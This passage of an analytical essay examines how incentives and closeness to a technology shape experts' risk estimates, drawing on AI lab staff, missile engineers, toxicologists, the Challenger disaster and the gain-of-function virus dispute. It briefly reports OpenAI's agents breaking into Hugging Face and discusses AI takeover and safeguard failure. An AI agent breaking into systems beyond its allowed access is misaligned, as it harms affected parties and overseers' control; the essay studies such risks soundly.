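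Incentives may have more influence on whether people believe it is right to keep building than on how dangerous they think AI is. In *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Chivers (2026) reports Coxon's view that Anthropic races ahead because it believes it is the only responsible laboratory. An employee who shares that belief can put the risk above 10% and still keep a well-paid job with a clear conscience. Large salaries would then give people a reason to trust their own company more than its rivals, without lowering their estimates of the overall danger.

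Moving to a rival can also replace one stake with another. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a 2025 court filing, but Fortune (2025) notes that he worked for Anthropic by then. His testimony may be accurate, but he was no longer risking his job by giving it, and it could help his new employer.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the possibility that safety staff could lose their jobs for talking to outsiders. The company had fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives the company's account that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".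 OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

The researchers give a different account. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the organisation OpenAI had asked to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

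Korbak, Wang and Balesni add in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the executive had given Wang access for recruiting, that she had asked for its removal, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. They deny leaking information to the press. They mainly fear that colleagues can no longer tell what is allowed and will stop raising concerns.

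OpenAI and the three researchers all have reputations to protect, and outsiders cannot tell whose account is right without the details. But staff can become more careful without knowing that. If they think they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups, some will say less. So if OpenAI's staff gave fewer public warnings after October, that would not show that they had become less worried.

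### Calm people without shares

Many researchers who own no shares in an AI company are not worried about extinction. Jordan is an emeritus professor, and Narayanan and Kapoor were working at a university when they argued that AI is a normal technology. If owning shares kept people calm, academics should have been much more worried than company researchers, but neither of the large surveys described earlier found that.

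Publicity does not explain their calm either. An academic predicting the end of the world in 2026 would probably have reached a larger audience than one predicting slow change. We could still attribute their calm to other motives, such as fear of ridicule from the reviewers that Field's interviewees described, or the reluctance to think ill of their life's work that Bengio noticed in himself. But Bengio and Russell also worked in universities, and they became worried.

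Paul Christiano's statements are hard to reconcile with the argument that people's positions make them cautious about what they say. Chivers reported in September that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano was still warning of an AI takeover in November, after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gave him more reason than most people to be guarded.

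### Why vivid cases cannot give rates

Zeteo collected warnings from nine people, and Axios counted more than 115 million views of Coxon's announcement. Neither number measures how many laboratory staff agree with him. An engineer who considers the risk negligible has no reason to announce it, and few newspapers would report it if one did. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers, but they may not be typical of the company's staff, because people tend to spend time with colleagues they choose and who work on similar problems.

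A petition hides disagreement more completely than a survey does. A survey can record a "no", while a petition shows only the people who said "yes". Assuming that nobody signs without agreeing,

share who agree = share who sign ÷ chance that someone who agrees will sign.

Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but we can't tell from the signatures how many employees agreed with it. Nobody knows what fraction of those who agreed had heard about it in time, felt safe signing it, or bothered to. Suppose 400 of a company's 5,000 employees sign a statement. If everyone who agreed with it signed, 8% of employees agree, but if only one in ten did, 80% agree.

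Resignations are even harder to count, because people leave for different reasons. Some leave for more money or a shorter commute and never publish a letter. The Next Web lists several safety leaders who left OpenAI from 2024 onwards, including Jan Leike, who wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike then joined Anthropic, so he had not given up on building AI. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he suspected others who had left shared his belief that OpenAI was close to AGI and unprepared for it, but he could not speak for all of them. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, he warned of a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was one, according to Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026).

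To estimate how many laboratory staff are worried, and whether money affects their views, someone would have to survey a random sample anonymously, ask how much equity each person holds, and keep surveying them after they leave or sell their equity. The companies have the staff lists needed to draw such a sample, but they also have an interest in the results.

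## How closeness to missiles, chemicals and spacecraft changed perceived risk

People who join an AI company get daily experience with its systems as well as a salary and shares. According to the proximity explanation, that experience could make them either calmer or more alarmed about AI. Both have happened with older technologies. Toxicologists fear chemicals far less than the public does, while some space shuttle engineers thought a fatal accident was about a thousand times more likely than their managers did.

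### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) is a study of how the United States came to build accurate nuclear missiles. MacKenzie interviewed engineers who had designed guidance systems, officials, and critics. A guidance system tracks a missile's position by measuring its acceleration, so a small error in one instrument can put the warhead far from its target. Military planners expressed accuracy as the radius of the circle within which half the warheads should land.

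The engineers knew how much judgement had gone into the estimate of the missiles' accuracy. Test missiles flew from California to a lagoon in the Marshall Islands, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic, through a slightly different gravitational field, and predicting their accuracy there required a model. Planners who depended on the missiles saw the estimate but little of the work behind it, and they trusted it more than the engineers did. People who favoured a different weapon trusted it least. In 1964 Senator Barry Goldwater, who supported crewed bombers, said publicly that the missiles were not dependable.

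MacKenzie drew this pattern as a curve, with distance from the people who produce knowledge about a technology along the bottom and uncertainty up the side. Uncertainty is fairly high among the makers, falls among committed users and is highest among outsiders who oppose the technology or back a rival. The dip in the middle is the certainty trough. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) says it is an oversimplification to expect the most confidence from the people closest to a technology and fear from the ignorant. He presents the curve as schematic, and it has no units, so it can't be used to work out how much more a maker should doubt than a user.

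The curve is about whether a technology works as its supporters say, not whether it is dangerous. A bomber enthusiast and a peace campaigner could both doubt that a missile would hit its target, but perhaps only the campaigner would fear the missile.

With AI, doubts about performance can raise or lower the estimated risk of catastrophe. Suppose a researcher sees a 60% chance that companies will build AI capable of overpowering humanity, and a 10% chance that, if they do, they will lose control of it. The overall risk is then 6%. If the researcher later doubts that the technology will get that far and lowers the first number to 20%, the risk falls to 2%. If the researcher instead doubts the safeguards and raises the second number to 30%, the risk rises to 18%.

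### Toxicologists and their own tests

In 1992 Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic published a survey of 170 American toxicologists and 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter account by Neil (Kraus's later name), Malmfors and Slovic, describes a large gap between the two groups. Forty percent of the members of the public surveyed said they did everything they could to avoid chemicals in daily life, and fewer than half recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make a person likely to get cancer.

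Toxicologists learn early that a chemical's harm depends on the dose, so knowledge probably explains part of the gap between their answers and the public's. College-educated residents of Portland answered slightly more like the toxicologists than other residents did. But people frightened of chemicals may also be less likely to become toxicologists.

In a later survey, *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues compared 150 Canadian toxicologists with 1,506 members of the Canadian public. For 36 of 38 hazards, the public was more likely than the toxicologists to answer "high risk". Yet the toxicologists had serious doubts about animal testing, their own main method. Two-thirds agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, but only 51% agreed that we can be reasonably sure a chemical will cause cancer in humans if a study finds that it does in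 animals. Among the public, 82% agreed with the second statement.

The toxicologists therefore resemble MacKenzie's engineers, who knew too much about their tests to trust them fully. But the toxicologists' doubts went with less fear, because they thought many positive animal tests were false alarms, whereas an engineer who doubts a safety valve has reason to be more afraid.

Where toxicologists worked also mattered. In the American survey, only 22% of those in industry accepted that a chemical which causes cancer in animals will do so in humans, compared with 49% in universities and 53% in government. The researchers repeated the question in Canada and then in Britain, where 312 toxicologists answered a survey that Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996) describe in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*. In both countries they also asked about animal tests in general:

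| Toxicologists who agreed | Animal reactions reliably predict human ones | A chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, industry | 68% | 42% |
| Canada, universities | 72% | 58% |
| Canada, government | 68% | 56% |
| Britain, industry | 52% | 30% |
| Britain, universities | 37% | 39% |
| Britain, government | 50% | 35% |

British toxicologists in industry trusted animal tests more than academics did until the question mentioned cancer. Then the industry toxicologists' agreement fell by 22 points, while the academics' hardly changed. This looks like an effect of incentives, since a company gains when tests show its product is safe and loses money when they show it is harmful.

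Toxicologists also have a scientific reason to distrust positive results from animal studies. In the British survey, 86% thought these studies overestimate the danger because some cancers appear only at very high doses. Toxicologists in industry did more product testing, so they may have seen more false alarms. Chance could also explain the Canadian gap or the British gap between industry and universities on the cancer question, but it is less likely to explain why all three surveys found a gap in the same direction.

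The British academics rated most of the 29 hazards in the survey higher than industry staff did, including several that had little to do with their employers, such as suntanning and alcohol. The larger share of women among the academics (38%, against 23% in industry) can't explain much of this difference, although women rated most hazards higher than men did. Even if women were 20 points more likely than men to call something a serious risk, their larger share would add only about three points to the difference between the groups, which was more than 15 points on six hazards.

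People's general outlook probably affected their views of risk too. Canadian toxicologists who thought nuclear power risky also tended to think street drugs risky, although knowing about one tells a person little about the other. Similarly, participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament who were more afraid of AI tended to be more afraid of pandemics. Slovic, a psychologist who helped run all these surveys, argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that values influence scientists' views of risk as well as the public's, particularly when scientists are working at the limits of their expertise. Everyone who estimates the risk of superintelligence is in that position, because nobody has built it yet.

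### Nuclear waste and different kinds of closeness

Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith compared 1,011 scientists and engineers in *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993). Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants.

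Closeness to the technology may not explain why physicists were calmer than biologists. A physicist may understand how a reactor works while a biologist understands what radiation does to living cells, so each could claim to know the hazard better. Most of them had probably never handled nuclear waste. Someone who cares a great deal about living things may also choose biology for that reason, and would then have been more worried than a future physicist before either began training.

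Closeness to AI is similarly ambiguous. An engineer who trains language models is close to the mechanism, while a researcher who tests whether a model will deceive its users is closer to the harm. If the two disagree about risk, comparing "people close to AI" with everyone else will average their views together and may show no difference.

For an earlier report, *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed what appear to be the same scientists, along with other groups in Colorado and New Mexico. They asked respondents how risky permanent storage was and how certain they felt about the risks of nuclear and chemical waste. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal weapons laboratory in New Mexico, paid for the work.

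| Group | Saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in permanent storage | "Very certain" about the risks |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group | 69% | 48% |
| General public | 56% | 33% |
| Members of business associations | 35% | 19% |
| State legislators | 27% | 27% |
| Scientists | 25% | 34% |

The environmentalists were the most certain about the danger, and the business members were the least. If the certainty trough were about danger, the environmentalists should have been the least certain, since they were the outsiders most opposed to the technology, and the business members, who might pass for committed users, should have been more certain. These answers do not refute MacKenzie, because a person who is sure that the containers will leak is certain about the danger while being very doubtful about the technology. They do show that a trough in one kind of certainty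 is a poor guide to the other.

### The shuttle's engineers and managers

Doubting the space shuttle's performance meant almost the same as fearing a disaster, because a major failure in flight would probably kill the crew. In January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch and all seven people aboard died. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, and wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers at NASA, the American space agency, gave the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at odds of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

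NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003. The chance of losing at least two was 39% if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure was right.

A safety officer told Feynman that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. The managers replied that NASA took much more care with crewed flights. Working with rockets had made the engineers familiar with the machine and had also given them a record of similar cases from which to estimate risk, while people who build AI have no comparable record.

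Estimates of the risk that the shuttle's main engines would fail only partly fit MacKenzie's account. An engineer at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put the chance at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the work, said 1 in 300, and their managers said 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The managers resemble MacKenzie's committed users, and the independent engineer, who was the most doubtful, resembles his outsiders. But the Rocketdyne engineer's estimate was about 33 times lower than the Marshall engineers', which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people closer to a technology doubt it more.

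### Habituation and knowledge of failure

People who work with a hazard every day can become used to it and sense less danger when nothing terrible happens. *Challenger* broke apart because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters that rubber rings were meant to seal. The gas had damaged such rings on earlier flights without causing an accident. On one flight it had eaten a third of the way through a ring. Tests had shown that a ring would fail only if the cut was three times as deep, so officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something was wrong. He compared the officials' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

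The 24 successful shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster were weak evidence of safety. If the risk of disaster was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%. The successes were only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate, so they gave little reason to prefer it, though they would have reassured almost anyone who watched them.

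Working with a technology every day can also make it seem more dangerous, because people see how it fails. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA to wait because cold weather would stiffen the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. They had seen worse O-ring damage after an earlier cold launch than after warmer ones, but their managers overruled them.

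The two effects can occur in the same people. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers as well as managers had gradually come to treat the damage to the rings as acceptable, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Some of those who objected to the final launch had gone along with earlier ones.

AI engineers see many small failures, which could make them either less worried or more worried. An engineer who has fixed hundreds of odd behaviours may come to regard the next one as routine, or may notice that nobody predicted any of them. If the effect of habituation is stronger, worry should decline slowly during quiet years and jump after an accident. If the effect of knowing about failures is stronger, people who investigate failures should worry more than those who see only the finished product, and their worry should grow with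 the number of cases they have handled. The small effect of seniority in the AI Impacts survey does not show which is stronger.

Habituation may also mislead people more in AI than it did at NASA. Each successful shuttle flight tested much the same machine that would fly next. AI companies replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so one model's safety record is weaker evidence about its successor.

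### Whether AI has a trough

Sociologists of science use the old phrase "distance lends enchantment" for the confidence people have in research they see only from afar. Citing MacKenzie, O'Donovan and colleagues expected people close to AI to be less certain than those one step removed. They believe their University College London survey supports this hypothesis, and write that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain.

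Some of the answers do sound like the doubts of people who build the technology. About 4% of the researchers worried most about AI performing poorly, and another 4% about how hard it is to understand. One wrote that the field still lacked a strong theory of what happens inside an AI.

But a survey of researchers alone can't reveal a trough, because a dip shows only in comparison with what is on both sides of it. The team had no group of committed users, such as executives who have staked a company on AI or officials who rely on it. It did use earlier polls to compare the researchers with the British public, who are further from the technology and seemed less positive about it. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

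O'Donovan and colleagues also found that opinions varied, but this doesn't show that people were uncertain. Half of a group could be sure that AI will transform medicine while the other half is sure it won't. To measure uncertainty, the team would have needed to ask how sure each person was. It could also have compared people by how closely they worked with AI, since 75% said that their job mostly involved AI and 20% said it somewhat did, but this was not among the five characteristics it tested against people's worries.

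MacKenzie's categories are also hard to apply when the makers disagree. Myanna Lahsen found it hard to separate makers from users even among climate modellers, and AI researchers are no easier to sort. An academic may train small models, use a company's large one every day and think the company's whole approach is mistaken.

If the technology in question is the large language model, the makers are researchers at the frontier laboratories, and the committed users include investors and companies that have rebuilt their business around it. On this reading, Yann LeCun is an outsider despite his Turing Award, because he is committed to a rival design, much as Goldwater was committed to bombers. MacKenzie's curve then correctly predicts LeCun's doubts about language models, which are part of why he is calm about the risk of extinction.

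If the technology is the methods for keeping AI under control, the makers are different people, including Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. Both doubt that present methods are good enough, as MacKenzie's engineers doubted their accuracy figures. The committed users would be product teams and executives who rely on the methods to release a model, and the doubtful outsiders would include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On this reading, more doubt about the methods means more fear of catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doesn't fit this pattern well, since he depends on the methods commercially and still warns publicly about AI risk.

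This could explain why famous AI builders disagree so sharply, since each is most doubtful about a different thing. But an observer can make the curve fit almost anyone by choosing the technology after seeing who is worried.

A fair test would fix the technology and the groups in advance. Researchers could choose one safeguard, such as a filter meant to stop a model from helping to make weapons. They could then ask the people who built it, the staff and customers who rely on it, and critics outside the company how often it will fail over the next year. Each person would give a best guess and a range, and separately estimate how much harm a failure could do. If there is a trough, the builders' ranges should be wider than the users', and the critics' wider still. After a year, researchers could check the company's records to see which group had been closest.

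## The dispute over dangerous virus research

The space shuttle flew 135 times, so anyone could later check what NASA's engineers and managers had said about its risk. Virologists and their critics have disagreed since 2011 about experiments that could start a pandemic, and nobody wants to test their risk estimates by waiting for an accident. Both sides published their calculations, and their estimates of the yearly risk from a laboratory differ by a factor of about 40 million.

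### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that often kills the people known to have caught it but does not spread reliably from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made it contagious between mammals, as *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* explains that the team altered H5N1 until it travelled through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread in people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, combined H5N1 with another flu strain and reached a similar conclusion. Researchers call this gain-of-function work because it gives a microbe a new ability.

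A board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended against publishing the details of the mutations. The World Health Organization then held a meeting whose participants, almost all influenza researchers, recommended publishing everything. Both papers came out in 2012. By then the lead authors and 37 colleagues had agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

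The argument intensified again in 2014, after staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mishandled anthrax and shipped a sample contaminated with H5N1. On 14 July the 18 founders of the Cambridge Working Group (2014) called for limits on creating "potential pandemic pathogens" until someone had assessed the risks quantitatively and objectively. Two weeks later 36 researchers replied under the name Scientists for Science. They were "confident" that research on dangerous microbes could be safe, and thought running laboratories well was a better defence than limiting experiments.

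### Who joined which side

Laboratory scientists were on both sides, so the dispute did not simply set people who handle viruses against people who study epidemics or policy. Fouchier and Kawaoka both signed with Scientists for Science, along with other well-known virologists such as Christian Drosten and Peter Palese, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*. CIDRAP's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens* describes most of the Cambridge founders as laboratory scientists and epidemiologists, with a few specialists in law, ethics and policy. (CIDRAP is a research centre in Minnesota whose director was one of the founders.) Wain-Hobson (2013), another opponent, was at the Pasteur Institute in Paris when he wrote in *Pandemic influenza viruses* that the experiments should stop.

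Two of the Cambridge founders, Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale, are laboratory microbiologists who defended the value of the experiments even after signing. In *Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Experiments with Pathogens of Pandemic Potential* (2014), they argued that only such experiments can prove that a particular mutation causes a particular ability. One of them had recently used the method on a different virus. But they objected to the belief that the risk was minimal, which they thought defied "hard evidence of human fallibility".

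Working in a high-security laboratory can be reassuring. In Duprex, Fouchier and colleagues' *Gain-of-function experiments* (2014), five scientists from both camps answered the same questions. Paul Duprex, a founder of Scientists for Science, said he felt secure when he put on his protective suit, because he knew how many backups would let him breathe and get out if the air supply or the electricity failed. He also trusted the guards, electricians and inspectors. Imperiale answered that accidents happen even in such laboratories, though he too worried that the government's restrictions were vague.

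So laboratory experience in general did not determine which side people took. Doing these particular experiments seems to have mattered more. Fouchier and Kawaoka may have learned from them that the work was safe, but they may also have been the kind of people who would choose such work, or have wanted to protect it.

### Two calculations from one record

Marc Lipsitch, the Harvard epidemiologist who organised the Cambridge group, and Thomas Inglesby, who worked on health security in Baltimore, tried to estimate the risk in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They started from accidents with the microbes that the US government regulates most strictly. Between 2004 and 2010, staff in "biosafety level 3" laboratories, the second-highest level of containment, caught four infections at work. The record covers 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate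 is about 0.2% per laboratory per year. This is a minimum, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels.

They then needed the chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak. Simple models of epidemics gave anything from 5% to 60%:

- Low estimate: 0.2% × 5% = 0.01% per laboratory-year
- High estimate: 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%, which they rounded to 0.1%

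If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be roughly 1% to 10%. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The lower figure seems to be a slip, though it does not affect the probabilities. Their own inputs (24% to 38% of seven billion people infected, and 1% to 60% of those infected dying) give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths.

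Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), used the same accident record but counted people instead of laboratories. About 10,000 people a year had access to the microbes, or 70,000 person-years in all, and none of the recorded infections involved a virus. He therefore took the rate as less than 1 in 70,000 and reduced it for his own laboratory's precautions:

- Infection, per person-year: 1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 1 in 10 million
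- Spread after an infection: 5% to 60% × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00025% to 0.003%

Ten people had access to Fouchier's laboratory. Multiplying the factors in his estimate gives, at the high end, one escape in 33 billion years. Fouchier pointed out that the Earth is about five billion years old and called the risk "negligible".

The table shows how much each step contributes to the gap between the two results and what Lipsitch and Inglesby said about it in their reply.

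| Fouchier's step | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only viral infections, and treat none as "fewer than one" | 4 | Leaves out bacterial infections but keeps the years of bacterial laboratories |
| Count ten staff, where the average laboratory had 34 | 3.4 | People with access spend very different amounts of time there |
| Sealed cabinets, protective clothing, training, working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
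| Vaccinate staff | 2.9 | Many workers in the accident record were already vaccinated |
| Give antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Many in the record had prompt treatment too |
| Infected staff shed less virus | 100 | Probably 5 to 8, if someone notices the infection in time |
| Quarantine exposed staff | 100 | Does nothing if nobody notices the exposure |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Undermines the reason for using ferrets |

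These steps multiply to about 39 million. Three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, contribute a factor of 100,000, and all the others together contribute only about 400. Fouchier had reasons for each of the three. For example, a quarantined worker might meet one person instead of the usual hundred or so. But he had no measurements of how well the precautions worked in practice, and he acknowledged that the 10 was an assumption.

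### The reply

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), agreed that an assessment should take some account of extra precautions, but objected to how Fouchier had handled the absence of viral infections. If an accident has a yearly chance *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as the highest plausible rate after *n* years without an accident. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, the rate could be as high as 0.15%, close to the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace.

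They also pointed out that all three of the CDC's recent accidents happened when staff sent out material they wrongly believed to be harmless. Sealed cabinets and vaccinated colleagues cannot protect the people who receive such a package. Workers outside the United States had caught viruses in high-security laboratories, and many infections go unreported.

In 2011 Fouchier called the virus he had created "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but he later argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would weaken the case for the experiments as well as the case against them. If only a quarter of ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to people, the risk would be a quarter as large. But health officials who used the mutations as a warning sign would respond to the wrong strain at least three times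 out of four.

Their most general objection was that a calculation with a tiny result may itself be wrong. Suppose there is a 99% chance that Fouchier's analysis is right and a 1% chance that his laboratory is no safer than average. The average rate is 0.01% to 0.12% per year, so that 1% chance adds a risk of between 1 in a million and about 1 in 80,000 per year. This is a hundred times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate but about 400,000 times higher than Fouchier's. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that Fouchier's analysis is wrong, so a more careful calculation of the precautions would hardly change it.

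Lynn Klotz, another critic, compared the two infection rates, one in a million per laboratory-year and two in a thousand, in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (2015). In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), Fouchier complained that Klotz had not worked out how the laboratory's precautions should change the numbers. He accepted three of Lipsitch and Inglesby's points but gave no new total. He agreed that the factor of 10 needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu strains, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from stealing a virus.

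### One laboratory or all laboratories

Fouchier mostly used his own laboratory as the reference class, while his critics used every laboratory. He wrote that each laboratory is unique, and nearly all of the gap between the two sides comes from features of his laboratory or of the viruses he made there. But like them, he started from the national record. They disagreed about how far untested precautions justify moving away from it.

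Fouchier also used a broad class of cases when it helped his argument. He noted that nobody had recorded a release in more than a century of influenza research, and that natural pandemics arrive about every 30 years. Much can depend on a single case, such as the 1977 epidemic. Casadevall and Imperiale saw strong circumstantial evidence that it began with a laboratory strain. Fouchier answered that nobody knows what happened, and that the epidemic could not count against a modern laboratory anyway because influenza researchers then worked with little containment.

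The critics also had to choose which accident records to use, so their outside view still left plenty of room for judgement. Lipsitch and Inglesby offered a second source, a US government institute where staff caught three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker each year. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would have a 10% chance of an infection each year, some 50 times the rate from their main source.

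Fouchier knew things that his critics could not, such as how much antibody his vaccinated staff had in their blood and which alarms would keep them out of a faulty room. Outsiders had to take much of this on trust, which is why Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted laboratories to report their accidents publicly and assessors to have no stake in the answer. Fouchier disclosed that his funders paid for this research. But close knowledge of a safeguard is most useful for predicting the failures it was built to stop, and less useful for predicting others, such as a colleague mailing the wrong tube.

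### What later years settled

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two dangerous coronaviruses deadlier or more contagious. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with criteria for deciding which projects to fund, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The change established who would decide and how, but it did not resolve the disagreement over whose probability estimates were right.

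Experience could not settle the dispute quickly either, because both sides should have expected a clean record so far. Fouchier wrote in 2015 that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. Only a handful of laboratories did this work. Six would have accumulated 60 laboratory-years in that time. At the critics' rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year, the chance of no infections over that period is 89%. At their high estimate of 0.12% for a pandemic, the chance of avoiding one is 93%.

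In *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) concluded that the promised benefits of this research had yet to appear. Supporters had always said that the benefits of basic research take time.

After COVID-19 the argument spread far beyond influenza. In *Virology under the Microscope* (2023), Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues wrote as working virologists that a "small but vocal group" had confused legitimate questions about safety with uncertainty over the pandemic's origin. Casadevall, Imperiale and Duprex, who had signed rival statements in 2014, all co-wrote the paper. They may have come to agree, or an attack on the whole profession may have made their old differences seem small.

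### Where AI and virus research meet

AI could raise the risk of a pandemic by helping people make a virus they otherwise could not. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. One was matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments, and models reached that level sooner than the experts had expected.

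A model that scores well on a written test may not be able to help a beginner do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little experience of biology, up to 39 sessions in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells.

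Five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks, compared with four in the group with AI (5.2%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The result is strong evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one. If AI had doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, a group of 77 would still have produced four or fewer successes about one time in ten.

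Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, give the median forecasts:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
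| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew laboratory work best, made the worst predictions. Their main mistake was to overestimate beginners, nearly a third of whom they expected to succeed without any AI. Someone who has grown cells for 20 years may forget how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

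Learning the results changed people's estimates a little. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of opinion narrowed noticeably. Opinions converged more than in the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, possibly because the experimental result was clear. But the participants had also seen one another's forecasts, which alone could have brought their estimates closer together.

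So the experts had expected too little of models on the written test and too much in the lab, but neither error shows that AI is harmless in biology. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, which are far less capable than later ones, and it provides little evidence about how much AI would help a trained biologist with one difficult step. When Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a new trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak in 2028 rose to 0.7%.

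### What AI has no record of

Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier could argue about the 0.2% figure because someone had counted four infections and 2,044 laboratory-years. They could also use past pandemics to estimate how far a flu virus spreads. Nobody can make the same calculation for an AI takeover. Researchers can count some smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but they have no agreed unit to divide them by, and models, hours of use and tasks would each give a different rate. They also have no data on how often an AI that escapes control would cause a catastrophe.

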